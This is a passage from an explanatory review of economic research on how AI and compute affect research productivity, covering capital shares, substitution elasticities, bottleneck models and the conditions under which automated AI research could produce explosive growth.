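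Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, use national accounts to estimate a higher capital share of about 20 percent. They take pay as a share of value added in the US research services industry and assign the rest to capital. They call this an upper bound, since other inputs such as energy may also contribute. With a 20 percent share, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson's method implies that growth would rise by 67 to 93 percent, or by 22 to 27 percent with total returns unchanged.

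A starting share between 7 and 20 percent therefore seems reasonable, and the paper's 6 percent is just below that range. Raising the share into the range would reduce the projected gain but not eliminate it, and would affect the gain less than the choice of γ or θ.

Data on AI developers' actual spending would allow a more direct comparison. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies track compute as a percentage of their total AI R&D spending, and rates this as highly feasible because they already keep the necessary accounts. That total includes costs other than labour and compute, so the other costs would have to be subtracted from it before the percentage could be used in place of β/(β+γ).

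## Does the result carry over to other sciences and to research done by AI?

The projected doubling assumes that other research would come to use computing as productively as image recognition does. Besiroglu and colleagues argue that this is plausible because different kinds of deep learning are so similar. Almost all use the same basic training method, and the vision data include transformers, a type of network that also performs well on computer code, chemistry and biology. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite Henighan and colleagues, who found that the best model size for a given compute budget follows nearly the same rule for images, language, mathematics and video.

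This is good evidence that prediction error responds to compute in similar ways across fields, but weaker evidence about research as a whole. Many vision papers aim only to improve a benchmark score. But a model that predicts how a molecule binds to a protein completes only one step in developing a drug, because chemists still have to make the molecule and doctors have to test it on patients. So β could be much lower for drug research than for the prediction model alone.

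Vision researchers also have plenty of labelled data, whereas determining protein structures takes slow, expensive laboratory work. If data and compute are complements, extra compute achieves less where data are scarce. Besiroglu and colleagues reply that developers can partly make up for scarce data by training larger models, and that important problems will attract investment in simulations, sensors and faster measuring equipment.

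Larger models can only partly make up for scarce data. The argument for them relies on a formula from Hoffmann and colleagues in which model size and data each contribute a separate term to the error. Enlarging the model shrinks only the model-size term, so the error can't fall below the data term. Investing in data is a better solution, but some of that money pays for people. A laboratory that hires technicians to produce training data may have a lower capital share than a vision team that downloads ImageNet.

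Deep learning could also change θ, which the projection holds fixed. Other researchers may find it hard to build on a model whose workings nobody understands, but they can easily copy and adapt it. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson leave open whether θ would rise or fall.

### Evidence from 27 disciplines

*The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*, which Neil Thompson wrote with Manso and Fu, compares AI with older methods across 27 disciplines. It uses 2,507 comparisons from 268 papers published between 2000 and early 2025. Each comparison covers two methods on the same task and reports their performance and the computing each one required. The older methods are either traditional statistics, such as logistic regression and random forests, or scientific computing, which mostly means simulations based on physical laws.

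| Result for AI | Against statistics | Against scientific computing |
|---|---|---|
| Better but costlier | 59.6% | 6.7% |
| Better and cheaper | 13.9% | 41.1% |
| Worse but cheaper | 2.8% | 44.8% |
| Worse and costlier | 23.6% | 7.4% |
| Average computing cost | about 10 times higher | about 614 times lower |

In one comparison, a neural network predicted patients' risk of disease with 95 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for the statistical method, but took about ten times as long to run. In another, a network estimated the properties of gravitational-wave sources about 10,000 times faster than the standard method, but its average error was 22 percent, compared with 18 percent for the standard method.

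The comparison with statistics fits the idea that deep learning uses more capital, but it doesn't show how much more. The study has no data on staff costs, which are needed to calculate capital's share of spending. For example, if a project spends $100 on computing and $100,000 on pay, a tenfold rise in computing costs raises the capital share from 0.1 to 1 percent, still far below the 29 to 44 percent implied by the vision estimates.

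AI lowers the computing bill for each simulation, but researchers can respond by running more simulations, so the comparison with scientific computing does not necessarily count against the paper. If σ is 1 and β and γ do not change, researchers will keep spending the same share of their budget on computing and run 614 times as many simulations. The capital share changes only if the new method also changes how much an extra run is worth compared with an extra researcher, which the study does not measure.

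Cheaper simulation is valuable even if β stays the same. Suppose all of a field's research capital were simulation computing and β were 0.03, roughly its current value in the paper's model. A 614-fold fall in cost would then raise idea output by about 21 percent for the same budget, but this one-off gain would not raise long-run growth.

Only about half of the comparisons report costs as numbers, and fields that rarely publish benchmarks are underrepresented. The results also vary by field. AI was both better and cheaper in 38 percent of comparisons in earth and space sciences, but in only 8 percent in the life sciences. Using a single β for all research is therefore a strong simplification.

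### What AI companies spend on staff

Frontier AI companies publish little about how they divide their research budgets, so it is hard to check the predicted capital share against their spending. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 estimate by Cottier and colleagues that researcher pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounted for most of the rest, the capital share would be well above 44 percent and perhaps close to two thirds.

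This supports the claim that deep-learning research is capital-intensive, but it doesn't confirm the predicted range. The cost of training a commercial model is partly a cost of making a product, so the capital share of research alone could be lower. A share of two thirds would exceed 56 percent, the level at which the paper's growth model no longer has a steady state.

The division of spending may also be changing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. They found no public data on what companies spend on running AI for research.

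### Can compute keep replacing researchers?

In the paper's steady state, capital per researcher grows at the same rate as ideas. At 2.1 percent a year, it rises about eightfold in a century and keeps rising without limit. The long-run result therefore depends on whether research can use ever more capital per person, which σ measures.

If σ is below 1, capital's share falls as capital becomes more plentiful. With σ at 0.75, for example, an eightfold rise in capital per researcher would cut a capital share of 34 percent to about 21 percent. In the very long run the share would approach zero, and the growth rate of ideas would approach

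(β+γ)n / (1−θ)

where β+γ now stands for the total returns to research inputs. With θ at 0.5 and population growth at 1 percent, this comes to about 1.2 percent if total returns rise to 0.61, as the paper's method implies, and 0.85 percent if they stay at 0.43. A higher capital share by itself makes no difference to the long-run rate.

Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, estimate σ for the whole US economy from 1968 to 2019. They measure research output by patent applications and allow the productivity of capital and labour to change separately over time. They find that σ is 0.7 to 0.8, significantly below 1. Research capital grew 3.4 percent a year, about as fast as patent applications, while research labour grew 2.1 percent.

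Growiec and colleagues conclude that a shortage of research capital has held back new ideas. This partly supports Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, because it suggests that more equipment would help now. But the same σ means that the benefit would fade as equipment became plentiful.

Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, although Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson report that other measures largely confirm their results. A bigger concern is their measure of capital. They calculate it from R&D investment in the US national accounts, which count spending on research itself, including researchers' pay, as investment. The capital stock therefore partly reflects past research effort, which makes it a poor guide to how well computers can replace people.

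Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, study AI companies directly, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used far more of it per employee. This gives an estimated σ of 2.58, which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes.

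Their other model assumes that researchers have to test ideas on AI systems nearly as large as the company's best. Progress then depends on how many such experiments a company can afford, and each one becomes more expensive as AI systems grow. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

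The data are too weak to choose between the two. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of experiments a company can run constant. Josh You of Epoch AI, in an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, gives a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with only 10 percent of R&D compute going to final training runs and the rest to experiments. Even the finding of strong substitution depends on how compute prices are calculated, and another method lowers that σ from 2.58 to 0.89.

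The vision papers, which gave a σ near 1, can't settle the question either, because they show only how well compute replaced human capital within the range of projects that researchers published. The growth model extends that relationship to far higher levels of compute per person.

The regression also can't show whether progress depends on the total amount of compute or on compute relative to the largest models of the time, because its year effects would absorb any rise in the compute a useful experiment needs. The difference matters for growth. If the compute needed per experiment grows as fast as the supply, researchers can never run more useful experiments, and accumulating compute does not speed up progress. β could still be positive in the vision data, because a team with more compute than its rivals would have an advantage.

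### Augmenting researchers and automating them

The main projection in *Economic Impacts of AI-Augmented R&D* treats deep learning as a one-time rise in β that makes researchers more productive without replacing them. AI could instead keep taking over tasks that researchers do now, in which case β would keep rising and γ would fall towards zero.

Besiroglu and colleagues mention this possibility and note that full automation would produce unbounded growth as long as θ is above zero. For that to hold at any positive θ, β must reach 1. With their own θ of 0.5 and total returns of 0.43, moving all the returns to capital would give growth of about 6 percent a year, which is very fast but still a steady state. If total returns had risen to 0.61, β + θ would exceed 1 and growth would explode.

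Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, offers a framework for the cases in between. (Charles Jones, who wrote the growth papers discussed earlier, is a different economist.) The framework treats research as a set of many tasks. The gain from AI depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks hold back research as a whole. The strength of these bottlenecks is another way of describing σ.

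Jones's main examples set σ at 0.5, so slow tasks count for much more than fast ones. Non-labour inputs initially receive one third of research spending and perform half the tasks. Each result below is the immediate increase in progress from the same budget.

| Change | Progress multiplies by |
|---|---|
| AI becomes infinitely productive, but performs only half of non-labour tasks | 1.44 |
| All non-labour inputs become infinitely productive | 2.25 |
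| Machines take over every human task at their current average productivity | 2.25 |
| Infinitely productive machines also take over 25% of human tasks | 4 |
| Infinitely productive machines also take over 90% of human tasks | 225 |

When machines are infinitely productive, only the tasks left to people limit progress. Progress then speeds up by a factor of 1 divided by the square of those tasks' share of the original budget. That share is two thirds if people keep all their tasks, which makes progress 2.25 times faster, and one fifteenth if they keep a tenth of them, which makes it 225 times faster. Widening the range of tasks that AI can do therefore matters far more than making it better at a few. For progress to become ten times faster, AI would have to take over at least about half of human research tasks, however productive it was.

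These ceilings depend heavily on the assumptions. If capital's initial share were between 7 and 20 percent, the range that seems reasonable for US research, infinitely productive machines would speed up progress by only 16 to 56 percent unless they took over new tasks. With an initial share of one third and a σ of 0.75, close to the estimate of Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, the ceiling would be a factor of about 5 instead of 2.25. At σ = 1, as in the vision paper, there would be no ceiling.

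The evidence for a σ of 0.5 comes from Ahmadpoor and Jones's study of research teams, which compared the contributions of different people. That value may not apply when machines replace people. Jones also gives a more intuitive argument from economics, where computers have sped up regression analysis by many orders of magnitude without a comparable increase in understanding. This seems right for economics, but mathematics and software design may have fewer steps that require physical experiments or slow data collection.

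### When would automated research accelerate itself?

AI research is a special case because better AI can also improve the researchers. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up with no growth in compute or human staff. The product of three elasticities has to exceed 1:

(return to research) × (effect of better AI on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI capability) > 1

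The return to research is the percentage improvement in algorithms that comes from 1 percent more research effort, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because both algorithmic efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year. They estimate the effect of algorithms on capability at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A one-point gain on the index must therefore make AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

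They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. They think the engineers probably overstated the gain, but also that the benefit of each additional point is increasing. The gain per point could therefore have risen above the threshold recently, even if the average over the whole period is below it.

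They do not use the vision estimates, but the two models are closely related. In the notation of Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, the return to research is (β+γ)/(1−θ), which is about 0.85 to 1.3 with the parameters in their growth calculation. Those values would put the threshold between 12 and 18 percent. This is only a rough check, because progress in vision and in AI algorithms may not be measured on the same scale.

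*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) looks more closely at bottlenecks. In its model, AI has to take over new research tasks quickly enough, because otherwise the remaining human tasks hold back progress. The compute needed for tasks AI already performs also has to fall quickly enough, because a fixed supply of compute has to cover more and more tasks as AI takes them over.

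Both conditions hold in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, which draw the uncertain inputs from ranges based on published evidence. Tadepalli points out that this is not a 49 percent probability of an explosion. In the central case, σ is 0.61 and new tasks become automated at more than three times the required speed. With σ at zero and the other inputs unchanged, they would still become automated at about 1.35 times the required speed. Continuing automation can therefore make up for a low σ, as in the model of Aghion and colleagues. But Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it does not resolve the concern from Whitfill and Wu's second model.

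Faster progress in AI does not necessarily spread to the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research sectors are linked and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes this condition as each dollar spent on running AI eventually returning more than a dollar of output. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

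Jones is more doubtful about growth in the whole economy because slow tasks hold back each field of research, and slow-moving industries then hold back total output. A tenfold acceleration would require AI to overcome bottlenecks in a large share of research, including fields that depend on physical experiments. Much smaller gains would still matter a great deal. Jones calculates that if productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times what they are today.
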